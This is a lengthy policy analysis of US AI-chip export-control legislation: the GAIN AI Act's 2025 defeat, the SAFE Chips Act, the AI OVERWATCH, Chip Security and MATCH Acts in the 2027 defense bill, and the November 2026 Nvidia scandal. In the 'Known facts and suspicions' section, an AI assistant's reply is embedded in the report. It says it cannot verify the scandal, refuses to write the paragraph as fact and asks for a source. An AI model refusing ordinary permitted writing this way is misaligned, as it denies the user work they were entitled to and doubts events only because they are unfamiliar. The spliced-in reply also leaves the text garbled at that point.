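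Critics had already raised a similar suspicion, accusing Anthropic of lobbying to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied the accusations in July 2026, during a debate over proposed US restrictions on Chinese AI (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*).

Anthropic asked for tighter controls on the H20 in March 2025, months before the GAIN AI Act existed, and it has continued to support export limits although the 2026 bills offer American buyers less. This makes it unlikely that the company only wanted priority access to chips. Its record doesn't show whether it is sincerely worried about Chinese AI or wants weaker competitors, because either motive would lead it to support the same bills.

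## Why did the GAIN AI Act fail in 2025?

The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority, passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of the fiscal 2026 defense bill, but the final text released in December omitted it. Neither chamber voted on removing it, and no lawmaker has publicly taken responsibility for the removal. The White House probably caused it by persuading House Republican leaders to reject the act. Nvidia's lobbying, objections to the act's design and its absence from the House's defense bill all contributed, but probably none would have been enough alone.

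### September to December 2025

On September 2, 2025, Banks and Warren submitted the bill as an amendment to the Senate's defense bill, according to the Congressional Record. Moolenaar's House version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (House Rules Committee, 2025), has the same date and nearly the same text. It also covers products "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to controlled chips, a phrase that companies would have found hard to apply.

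The House blocked the proposal within days. The Speaker chooses the Republican members of the Rules Committee, which screens amendments to the defense bill. The committee's *House Report 119-255* (2025), dated September 9, allowed votes only on amendments it had listed. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had offered the GAIN AI Act together, but the committee kept it off the floor, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

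Three of the committee's Republicans joined the Democrats to allow a vote on repealing the 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war in Iraq, so a few Republicans could have saved the chip amendment too.

The House passed its defense bill on September 10 by 231 votes to 196. The bill omitted the GAIN AI Act, the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). Since all three were missing, House leaders may have wanted to avoid the issue of chip exports altogether, whatever they thought of the GAIN AI Act.

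The Senate took longer. Wicker had put the bill in his manager's amendment by September 5, and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the top Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, backed it too, Mintz reported. Later that month Senate Republicans debated removing it, and the administration pressed them to remove or soften it, according to a UBS newsletter. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reported that Sacks wanted it removed before the Senate voted, but the defense bill stalled, and a government shutdown then made the timing even less certain.

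On October 9 the Senate passed the defense bill 77 to 20, with the GAIN AI Act still in it despite Sacks's opposition. But the provision was in a package of amendments that Washington Technology called "noncontroversial," so no senator had to vote on it separately. Supporters could say that the Senate had passed their bill, but could not show how many senators would have voted for it alone.

Banks then revised the bill. On October 23 he said the changes did not alter its intent and that "we've made it stronger in a lot of ways" (Bloomberg Government, *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill*, 2025). In November he saw "growing support" for the bill (Daily Caller News Foundation, *Sen. Banks ‘Very Suspicious’ Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill*).

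By November 19, however, the White House Office of Legislative Affairs had joined Sacks's campaign, and administration officials were calling important lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Scalise, to ask them to oppose the bill. Axios put its chances at "slim to none". In early December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said the bill was not expected to survive. The House Armed Services Committee released the final text without it on Sunday, December 7.

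### Huang's visit on December 3

Four days before that release, Huang met Trump and then met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. In his meeting with Trump, Huang argued against the GAIN AI Act and state AI laws, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. When reporters asked Trump whether he had made his own views on export controls clear to Huang, he replied, "He knows," according to The Star's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang after discussion about export controls* (2025).

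On Capitol Hill, Huang told reporters that he supported export controls and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". The sponsors made a similar case for the bill. He also said that Nvidia could not degrade the chips it sold to China because the Chinese "won't accept that" (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). When asked whether Beijing would accept the H200, he said "We have no clue" (Taipei Times, 2025).

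Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, called the discussion with Huang "very healthy", but John Kennedy of Louisiana, another Republican on the committee, stayed away and said, "I don't consider him to be an objective, credible source". Democrats were not invited. Warren complained that Huang wanted to "lobby Republicans in secret" and asked for a public hearing. She also wrote to Lutnick that day, urging him to keep the existing limits on chip sales to China.

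Huang's visit probably did not cause the bill's defeat, given the timing. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported at 12:50 p.m. Washington time on December 3 that lawmakers had left the bill out. At 3:16 p.m., *Nvidia’s Huang Talked H20, Blackwell Chips With Senators* (Reilly, 2025) reported Rounds's account of the Senate meeting. By then the White House had been lobbying House leaders for at least two weeks. Huang could still have helped prevent a last-minute reversal, since the text was not yet final. The visit may have had more influence on the decision about the H200, which Trump approved for sale to China five days later.

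### Who could have kept it out?

The leaders of each chamber, of the two Armed Services committees and of the committees of jurisdiction could each have blocked the bill during the final negotiations.

In November 2025 Mike Rogers of Alabama, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that negotiators add things "when the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. The four corners are the chair and top minority member of the responsible committee in each chamber. For export controls, they were Scott and Warren in the Senate and Mast and Meeks in the House. The Semiconductor Industry Association copied all four on Neuffer's September letter asking Congress to drop the bill.

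| Lawmaker | Role in 2025 | Position on the GAIN AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Johnson (R-La.) | Speaker of the House | No known public position |
| Steve Scalise (R-La.) | House majority leader | No known public position; the White House asked him to oppose it |
| Mike Rogers (R-Ala.) | Chaired House Armed Services | No known public position; wanted the four corners to agree on added measures |
| Roger Wicker (R-Miss.) | Chaired Senate Armed Services | Put it in his manager's amendment |
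| Jack Reed (D-R.I.) | Top Democrat on Senate Armed Services | Backed it |
| Tim Scott (R-S.C.) | Chaired Senate Banking | No known public position |
| Elizabeth Warren (D-Mass.) | Top Democrat on Senate Banking | Led it with Banks |
| Brian Mast (R-Fla.) | Chaired House Foreign Affairs | No known public position on the bill, but supported its aim |
| Gregory Meeks (D-N.Y.) | Top Democrat on House Foreign Affairs | No known public position |

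The known supporters were all senators, which helps explain why the White House concentrated on the House. Mast did not obviously disagree with the senators. He told an industry conference that he wanted American and allied companies "to be the recipients of the highest tech first", according to MeriTalk's *House Foreign Affairs Panel Plans to Soon Codify Trump AI Action Plan*.

Mast and Scott were also negotiating over other measures for the defense bill. Mast got parts of a State Department reauthorization into the bill, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds NDAA Passage with HFAC-led Amendments* (2025). Scott got three of his priorities in. Either might have been reluctant to use his influence on the GAIN AI Act, which the White House was trying to stop.

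Scott's silence as chair is harder to interpret than Mast's. In Fox Business' *Scott pushes 'aggressive posture against China'*, Scott called for toughness on China and mentioned the recent "chip conversation", but did not call for the GAIN AI Act or any other limit on chip sales. He may have privately objected to the bill, or he may have liked it but not wanted to criticize Trump.

### Testing the explanations

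The negotiations over the defense bill also covered the FIGHT China Act, which limits American investment in Chinese technology, and Trump's proposal to stop states from passing their own AI laws.

| Measure | In the Senate's bill? | In the House's bill? | White House | Committees of jurisdiction | In the final text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Yes | No | Against | Warren for; Scott silent | No |
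| FIGHT China Act | Yes | No | No known campaign against it | Scott a cosponsor | Yes |
| Ban on state AI laws | No | No | For | Divided | No |

The lack of a House counterpart cannot by itself explain the GAIN AI Act's defeat. The FIGHT China Act survived even though, as Nextgov/FCW reported, it too had been in the Senate's bill but not the House's. Still, the lack of a counterpart put the GAIN AI Act's supporters at a disadvantage, because House negotiators had no text of their own to defend and could kill the measure by not agreeing to it. House leaders had helped create that disadvantage in September, when the Rules Committee refused to allow a vote.

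Committee jurisdiction is a stronger possible explanation. A refusal by Scott or Mast might have been enough to keep the bill out, if Rogers had applied the same standard to it as to the ban on state AI laws. Chairs did use this kind of power in the 2025 talks. The Washington Examiner reported that repealing sanctions on Syria was a sticking point until Mast dropped his objections.

Scott also had a possible reason to refuse the GAIN AI Act. He wrote in the Senate Banking Committee's *Year in Review* (2025) that he had promised to "restore the Committee to regular order", meaning that bills should go through committee before they reach the floor. The GAIN AI Act had skipped that step. His committee was responsible for both that bill and the FIGHT China Act, so his support for the FIGHT China Act could explain the different results without White House involvement. But there is no public evidence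 that Scott or any of the other three refused the GAIN AI Act.

The bill's design drew serious objections, but they do not explain the timing of its failure. The first version, for instance, defined a country of concern as one that hosted, or intended to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to a country under a US arms embargo. The Director of National Intelligence would have decided which countries met that definition, so a company might not have known which customers the bill covered until the government told it. The definition could have affected a friendly country that let China use a naval base.

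These design flaws probably lost the bill some support and gave members a respectable reason to oppose it, but they weren't decisive. If they had been the real problem, the White House should have become less hostile as Banks revised the text. In September the administration had been willing to see the bill softened, but in November, after the revisions, officials were asking Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Negotiators who only disliked the wording could also have used the newer version or written their own.

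Nvidia opposed the bill throughout September, but Microsoft and Amazon supported it and the Senate passed it, so Nvidia's lobbying was not enough by itself. Between October and December, the decision moved to the House, and the White House increased its pressure there. Bloomberg's account, carried by TTNews, presented the result as a lobbying victory for Nvidia but also reported that the White House had lobbied against the bill. The two efforts can't be fully separated, since Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang may have helped convince the White House to oppose it.

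White House opposition probably mattered more than Nvidia's. Banks had presented the bill as an "America first" measure to appeal to Trump. If Trump had endorsed it, House Republican leaders would have had little reason to protect Nvidia from it. If Nvidia had stayed neutral while the White House made the same calls to Scalise, the bill would probably still have failed.

White House opposition is therefore the only explanation that was probably sufficient on its own once the bill depended on the House. The White House still failed to get its ban on state AI laws, even though Trump publicly asked for it and House Republican leaders pressed for it. But it needed much less influence to stop the GAIN AI Act than to pass that ban, because many people have to agree to add a measure, and one person with enough power can keep it out.

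This conclusion rests on timing and on anonymous accounts of the White House's calls. Nobody has reported how Scalise answered or whether Johnson gave the negotiators an instruction. If Scott had already refused, the bill would have failed even without the White House's opposition.

Leaving the GAIN AI Act out did not endanger the rest of the defense bill. The Senate's vote on the final version had the same totals as its October vote. Some senators may have switched sides, but there was no net loss of votes.

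### Why the SAFE Chips Act then stalled

China hawks were already preparing a stricter bill. Ricketts and Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act on December 4, 2025, the day after news broke that the GAIN AI Act had been left out of the defense bill. The defense bill's text was due within days, so the SAFE Chips Act had no realistic chance of being added and had to start as a separate bill.

The Senate referred the bill to the Banking Committee the same day, and the legislative tracker BillTrack50 lists no later action. Scott, the committee's chair, did not schedule a vote. Four more senators joined the original six sponsors, making five Republicans and five Democrats. Three of the Republicans (Banks, McCormick and Ricketts) sat on the committee, which had 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats. If every Democrat on the committee had voted with those three, it would have approved the bill 14 to 10.

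In December 2025, UBS described the Senate Banking Committee as "preoccupied with crypto legislation", meaning a bill to set rules for trading digital assets. On January 14, 2026, Scott postponed the committee's vote on that bill because negotiations were continuing, according to the committee's *Scott Statement on Market Structure Markup* (2026). The committee later approved the bill 15 to 9.

This explains a delay of some months better than it explains a year without a vote. The committee found time for a hearing on AI in 2026, and Huang declined Warren's invitation to it, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators*. The Senate also passed another chip bill without taking up the committee's time. Rounds's Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report chip smuggling, had been with the committee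 since April 2025. On May 20, 2026, the Senate took it from the committee and passed it by unanimous consent, meaning no senator objected, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

The SAFE Chips Act was much less likely to pass that way. A senator could support Rounds's bill as a way to help enforce Trump's rules, but after the H200 decision of December 8, the SAFE Chips Act would have overruled the president.

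On December 19 Mast introduced a bill that was easier for Republicans to defend, the AI OVERWATCH Act. At that point it called for review by Congress rather than a ban, so a member could vote for it without directly reversing Trump. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) presented it as the House Republican response to the H200 decision. Banks had joined the SAFE Chips Act as a sponsor, but he was still promoting the GAIN AI Act in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026). The hawks were therefore dividing their effort among three bills.

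Thune, the Senate majority leader, could have tried to bring the SAFE Chips Act to the floor without waiting for Scott. He would probably have needed 60 votes to end debate, and Trump could still have vetoed the bill. A floor vote would also have made every Republican senator choose publicly between the China hawks and Trump. There is no public sign that Thune considered trying, or that Johnson offered to take up the bill in the House. Their reluctance to force that choice probably did more to stop the bill than the committee's crowded schedule.

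## How did three bills get into the 2027 defense bill?

While the SAFE Chips Act waited in Scott's committee, the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up other chip bills. Mast chairs that committee, so he could schedule votes on his own legislation. Between January and April 2026, the committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. In July, Wicker put all three in the manager's amendment to the Senate's defense bill. House leaders did not schedule a floor vote on any of the three, though they did allow one on the Remote Access Security Act, which passed easily.

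| Bill | Where and when | Vote | Who did not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Full House, January 12 | 369–22 | 22 Republicans |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | House Foreign Affairs, January 21 | 42–2, one present | Andy Barr (R-Ky.) and Rich McCormick (R-Ga.) against; Darrell Issa (R-Calif.) present |
| Chip Security Act | House Foreign Affairs, March 26 | 42–0 | Nobody |
| MATCH Act | House Foreign Affairs, April 22 | 36–8 | Eight members, not named in the committee's summary |

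### What the committee approved

The January vote was so one-sided because Mast had made a deal with Meeks, the committee's top Democrat. In December 2025 Meeks had introduced a bill to ban sales of the most advanced chips, including the H200, to countries of concern. Mast's bill only let Congress review sales. They agreed to ban sales of the strongest chips and let Congress review sales of the H200. Meeks said the ban would stop Blackwell sales for at least two years, but according to Roll Call he added, "I wish the bill before us today directly prohibited the sale of H200s."

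Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, then proposed adding a nonbinding statement that selling H200s to China, as Trump's latest decision allowed, endangers national security. Republicans were willing to give Congress a say over Trump's future decisions, but the committee rejected the statement along party lines after Mast objected that it would "disregard" the conditions the bill already placed on sales.

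Mast argued that Congress should not interfere with chips for video games. "This is not about kids playing Halo on their televisions," he said. "It is about the future of military warfare."

Barr and McCormick did not explain their votes at the meeting. McCormick (not Dave McCormick, the Pennsylvania senator who backs the limits) does not seem to oppose export controls in general. In April the committee unanimously approved his bill on how federal agencies settle disputes over export controls. Issa, who voted "present", worried that the review would hold up production.

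The Chip Security Act was easier to support because it takes no decision away from the president. Huizenga said it "directly supports the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommendations" and had benefited from technical help from the administration and comments from industry, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Moolenaar also tied it to Trump's plan. A Republican could vote for it to catch smugglers without taking a position on what Nvidia should be allowed to sell.

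The MATCH Act came up on April 22 with 21 other bills, most of them about export controls. Ten of the 22 passed with no votes against. The MATCH Act drew eight, and only two other bills that day drew at least as many, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). One was on synthetic biology, and the other would let the secretaries of state, defense and energy propose export rules. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered an amendment to the MATCH Act and withdrew it, but that does not show how he voted on the bill.

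Mast argued that the MATCH Act would keep China dependent for years: "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). Moolenaar's Select Committee had recommended the bill a week earlier, in a report on how China builds its chip industry by legal and illegal means (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*).

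The committee's summary does not include the eight opponents' reasons. One obvious objection is that the MATCH Act could impose American rules on companies in allied countries, while the other two bills mainly govern American chips.

### Why the full House did not vote

A bill approved in committee may not get a floor vote, because Scalise controls the House schedule. Members can get around their leaders with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 members sign it. Republicans who signed would have been publicly defying Johnson and Scalise, and probably Trump as well.

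House leaders were willing to bring some export control legislation to a vote. On January 12, nine days before the committee voted on the AI OVERWATCH Act, they brought up the Remote Access Security Act under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that allows no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. Members debated the bill for less than 14 minutes and passed it about three hours later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026).

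Judging by the committee vote, the AI OVERWATCH Act could probably have won two-thirds of the House too. The most likely reason the bills were treated differently is that they would affect the president's power differently. The Remote Access Security Act would let the administration extend export controls to remote use of an item after finding that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Trump could choose not to use that power. The AI OVERWATCH Act would take away his power to approve Blackwell sales, and his adviser Sacks had publicly attacked it.

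That explanation fits the Chip Security Act less well, since the bill leaves the president's licensing decisions alone and the committee had approved it unanimously. House leaders may not have wanted to use floor time on a bill that was likely to stall in the Senate. They may also have expected to handle all the chip measures together in the defense bill.

The Remote Access Security Act did stop in the Senate. It arrived on January 13 and went to the Banking Committee, which had had a companion bill by Senator McCormick since December 17, 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. In early June, Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed the House bill's arrival in the Senate as its last action. McCormick sits on the committee, but Scott decides what it votes on. A floor vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act would have sent that bill to Scott's committee too, so the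 sponsors had good reason to prefer the defense bill.

### The House's defense bill had no matching provisions

In June Mast tried to add the AI OVERWATCH Act to the House's defense bill. Thirty-six other members submitted the amendment with him, including Meeks and three other Democrats, according to the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026). Most of the Republicans who had led the House effort signed it too. The coalition was much broader than the one behind the GAIN AI Act amendment in 2025, which Moolenaar had offered with one Democrat.

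The House Rules Committee sent the defense bill to the floor under a structured rule, which let members offer only the amendments the committee had listed. None of the 320 listed amendments contained the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act or the MATCH Act.

The sponsors did get other amendments onto the list, which appears in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. Mast had one on payment for unused military leave and another on the workload of military personnel. Huizenga had one on sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain, and Baumgartner had one adding $5 million for research on explosive materials. The House adopted all four by voice vote as part of large packages.

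The House passed its defense bill on July 22, eight days after news reports said the Senate's amendment would include the three chip bills. LaHood won a provision against Chinese semiconductors made on silicon carbide, a material used in power electronics. The provision limits what the Pentagon may buy and doesn't affect what American companies may export.

The House's starting text almost certainly lacked the three bills too, because Mast and Huizenga wrote their June amendments to add their bills to it.

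The defense bill the House passed included the SAVE America Act, a bill on voter eligibility, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). House leaders evidently did not object to including unrelated measures in a defense bill. They more likely wanted to avoid a vote on chips, or preferred to settle the matter in private talks with the Senate.

### What Wicker agreed to in July

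In the Senate, Banks and Warren led the effort to put the bills in the defense bill. On July 14, news broke that Wicker's manager's amendment would include all three. According to a news report that Banks's office reposted the next day, this was a sign of broad support among senior senators, but there was also significant opposition from the technology industry. The White House had given technical help with the text.

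The announcements overstated what Wicker's decision did for the bills. He planned to offer the package on the Senate floor, where senators would still have had to adopt it. On the same day, Democrats voted against opening debate on the defense bill, so there was no bill on the floor to attach the package to. The GAIN AI Act had got further in 2025, when the full Senate passed a defense bill that contained it.

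By then the sponsors had softened the AI OVERWATCH Act. They cut the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months and, judging by the July summary from Banks's office, dropped the cancellation of existing licenses.

The shorter ban may be a smaller loss for the sponsors than it seems, because Congress passes a defense bill every year. Lawmakers could extend the ban in the defense bill due around December 2027, months before the ban expires. But they would have to win the same fight again, and by then Nvidia could argue that Blackwell is an old chip.

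The MATCH Act also became milder. Baumgartner changed the text twice at the April markup, and by December negotiators had agreed to let ASML service restricted machines in China with US permission. This concession is important because chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so a complete ban on servicing would have gradually made the machines China already owns less useful. The effect of the softer text depends on how often the US government grants permission.

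Cotton's Chip Security Act, which Wicker agreed to include, would require a way to track the location of advanced chips and make exporters report diversion or tampering, Roll Call reported. Its supporters had less left to concede, because Huizenga's June text already let companies meet the tracking requirement with audits and attestations instead of location checks.

Nobody involved has said publicly who asked for each change. The White House or Nvidia may have asked for some of them, but a sponsor may also have given something up early to win over a hesitant colleague.

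### Why the bills did better than in 2025

Trump's H200 decision gave supporters a new reason to act. Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act 11 days after Trump announced the decision, and the committee voted on the bill eight days after the Commerce Department put the decision into a rule. The decision also gave Democrats and Republicans a shared complaint, that a president could change the policy without asking Congress. It explains less about the other two bills, because the Chip Security Act was already seven months old by then and the MATCH Act is about equipment.

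Smuggling cases did more for the Chip Security Act. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026), an opinion article, used two of them to argue for the bill:

- On March 19, 2026, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. Prosecutors accused them of conspiring to sell Chinese buyers billions of dollars' worth of servers containing restricted chips. Liaw was a co-founder and senior vice president of a publicly traded American manufacturer.
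- On March 25 the department announced a case against two Americans and a Chinese national over an alleged plan to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million.

If the 600 items in the second case were single chips, each would have cost about $283,000, more than ten times a reasonable price for an H200. They were probably servers with several chips each. If each server held eight, a common number, the order would have come to 4,800 chips.

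The defendants in the first case allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. That could deceive an inspector who counts boxes. A location check would be harder to evade, because a dummy server has no chip to respond to the signal. The case therefore supports Cotton's tracking requirement better than it supports Huizenga's text, which an audit might satisfy.

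The committee approved the Chip Security Act the day after the second case became public. The timing must have helped, but committees normally announce such meetings days ahead, so the case came too late to have prompted the vote. Opponents can also cite the arrests as evidence against the need for a new law, since prosecutors brought both cases under existing ones. Supporters would answer that an indictment usually comes after the chips have left.

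Opponents of the defeated GAIN AI Act had complained that it skipped the committees, so in 2026 the sponsors first got all three bills through the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They also recruited prominent senators from both parties. Ricketts introduced the MATCH Act in the Senate with Schumer, Kim and Jim Risch, the Idaho Republican who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee.

Wicker was probably open to chip limits before this preparation, since he had accepted the GAIN AI Act in September 2025 without any committee vote. The preparation didn't get the bills into his amendment, and the committee votes mattered more for the later talks with the House. As in 2025, the House's defense bill had no matching text. But this time Mast and Meeks had both publicly backed the AI OVERWATCH Act, and their consent was half of what Rogers had said an added measure needed.

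Compromise probably mattered most for that bill. Without the deal on the H200, Mast would have had to choose between Republicans who would not overrule Trump and Democrats who wanted a full ban. The later cut to 18 months also made the bill easier for the administration to accept. The Chip Security Act, with no votes against it in committee, needed much less bargaining.

### Objections from the Netherlands and China

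The Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, whose deep ultraviolet lithography machines can help produce AI chips. The bill would apply American controls if an allied government refused to adopt its own, so the United States would restrict ASML if the Netherlands did not.

American toolmakers also have a fair complaint, since they lose Chinese customers to foreign rivals when only American rules apply. But the United States needs Dutch officials to help enforce the controls, and they may help less if Congress has forced the policy on them. The concession on servicing would ease some of that pressure on the Dutch and may have been a response to them, although no negotiator has said so.

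China objected to all three bills. After news of Wicker's amendment, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said Beijing would "firmly reject inserting negative content about China into the draft legislation". *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) also quotes Liu's claim that supply chains grow out of "the law of the market and the choices of businesses". That argument was weak because the Chinese government had told its own companies not to buy the H20.

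The Dutch objection was more dangerous for the bills than China's. A member of Congress who wants to be tough on China loses nothing by ignoring its embassy, and may even quote its complaint as proof that the bills would work, but may hesitate to punish an ally. American trade groups also used the Dutch complaint in their September letter against the bills, arguing that the MATCH Act would harm diplomacy.

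China could put more pressure on Trump than on Congress. Trump was trying to keep good relations with Xi, and Beijing could make trade talks harder if the bills moved forward. But the embassy's statement contained no specific threat.

### September and the delay

Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September. On September 23 Schumer, Warren and Kim held a news conference to demand votes on the chip bills, and Schumer said Trump "could take action today" to keep advanced AI technology from China. He was right that Trump didn't need Congress, since the Commerce Department can tighten its own rules, but this weakened the argument for waiting on legislation.

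Republicans could point out that Democrats had blocked debate in July on the defense bill that was supposed to carry the measures. Democrats could oppose that bill and still support a separate vote on chips, because their objections were to the bill's cost and the war with Iran. But they needed Republican help to get that vote, because Thune controlled the Senate's schedule.

The news conference was partly campaigning, with the midterm elections less than six weeks away. It put Republicans in an awkward position, because voting for the bills during Xi's visit could embarrass Trump and voting against them could make a candidate look soft on China. But Schumer and Warren had both been sponsoring chip legislation since well before the visit.

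The visit did not cause the delay. In late July, ASA's *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, a trade association's summary, had already predicted that the Senate would take up its version in the fall and that the two chambers would probably not vote on a compromise until after the midterms. The House had made a quick agreement less likely by adding measures unrelated to chips, including the voting bill, a provision renaming the Department of Defense the Department of War, and a ban on military health insurance covering gender-affirming care.

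Both sides could benefit from the extra months. Nvidia and AMD asked the White House to help remove or weaken the chip provisions, and the Information Technology Industry Council wrote to Congress opposing them. Supporters could keep negotiating over the text, and Republicans who did not want to choose between Trump and the China hawks could wait until after the election.

By October 15 the Senate's defense bill had passed only in committee, as Cooper and Burke noted. Warren, Mast and Meeks had all backed the AI OVERWATCH Act by then, leaving Scott as the only one of the four committee leaders responsible for export controls who had not.

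## What did the Nvidia scandal of November 2026 change?

In early November 2026, news broke that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips. US authorities suspect her of spying for China. Within a month, Jensen Huang had resigned and returned. In the same period, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Banking chair Tim Scott, two Republican leaders who had not publicly backed the chip bills, endorsed export limits. The Senate's version of the defense package had included all three bills since July, but the scandal probably made it much harder for Republican leaders to remove them.

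### Known facts and suspicions

I can't verify the November 2026 Nvidia scandal, so I haven't written this paragraph as fact. If you share the source passage, I can write the paragraph from it and, if the events are part of a fictional scenario, make that clear.

Alice Huang is suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and Megaspeed of helping China get restricted chips. Either could be true without the other. Beijing has denied that Alice Huang is a spy. Jensen Huang has said that he does not believe she is one, and that US officials never gave him a defensive briefing, a warning for people a foreign intelligence service may be targeting (PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026)). He also told House members that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China. Federal investigators are examining whether anyone illegally rerouted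 Nvidia's chips (Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026)).

Huang no longer disputes that smuggling happens. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Scott (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the supply chain is complicated because Nvidia sells chips to companies that build them into computers. That may be a fair defense of Nvidia, but it also supports the case for the Chip Security Act. If Nvidia loses track of a chip once a computer maker has bought it, Nvidia can't tell from its sales records where the chip ended up.

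How well the bills fit the Megaspeed case depends on what happened. If someone shipped chips from Singapore to China, a location check might have caught it. If the chips stayed in Singapore and Chinese companies used them over the internet, only limits on remote access would have helped, because a location check would have shown the chips where they were supposed to be. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking tools and is not relevant to the case.

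### Johnson and Scott

By November 10, lawmakers and advocates who supported new limits were saying that the news made such limits more likely, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). People campaigning for a bill have an interest in saying that it is gaining support, so Johnson's remarks two days later are better evidence. He told reporters that he favored limiting China's access to the technology and saw "a developing consensus in Congress", as quoted in Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

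Those remarks mattered because the House had been the main obstacle, though they did not commit Johnson to any particular bill. House leaders had kept chip limits out of the House defense bill two years in a row, and the GAIN AI Act failed in 2025 after the White House lobbied them. By December 3, leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the three bills, and only Scott had yet to consent.

Scott gave his endorsement that morning, shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, called it "a significant endorsement". In his opening statement, Scott said that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and he asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". If advanced chips were going to China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix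 (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The agreement does not go that far, because Commerce could still license H200 sales to China, subject to review by Congress. But Scott was talking mostly about smuggling and workarounds, and a senator can want to stop those while accepting some legal sales.

It would have been awkward for Scott to question Huang about chips in China while holding up the bills meant to keep them out. But negotiators were about to finish the defense bill, so he would have had to decide within days anyway.

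### What Huang now says about export controls

Huang answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors for about 12 hours on December 1. He had agreed to appear after Republicans threatened a subpoena, according to CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify as Congress raises concerns*. Mast said afterward that Huang had answered most questions with "I don't know" or "I don't recall", and that if those answers were true, they showed "willful blindness" to the military uses of Nvidia's chips.

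Moolenaar was also dissatisfied, saying Huang had professed to know nothing about China's Ministry of State Security or its national security laws. Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) quotes him saying Huang's "national security credibility has taken a serious hit". This could hurt Nvidia's lobbying, because much of its case against the bills depends on lawmakers accepting Huang's judgment about which sales are safe.

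It is less clear how far Huang has changed his mind about the bills. In September, Nvidia and AMD were asking the White House to help remove or weaken the chip provisions. At the Senate hearing, Banks reminded Huang of Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Faisal reports that Huang replied that he did not recall the comment. The exchange does not show that Huang supports a ban on Blackwell sales, though Banks evidently believed that Huang had changed his position.

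Huang had already expressed general support for export controls to reporters in December 2025, while he was lobbying against the GAIN AI Act. In his written statement to the House in December 2026, he repeated an old argument that shutting American suppliers out of China could help Huawei grow. He did accept that national security must determine which sales the government permits, but Nvidia could agree to that principle under either the current rules or the new bills.

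Nvidia now requires smaller cloud firms abroad to use its tracking software, which weakens the trade groups' argument that a tracking law would scare off foreign buyers. The company may still prefer its own system to a legal requirement because it could change that system whenever it liked.

### The pressure on Lutnick

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick became a target because his department licenses chip exports. Lawmakers had criticized him over the administration's refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, and by November 12 senior White House officials were discussing whether to push him out, Reuters reported.

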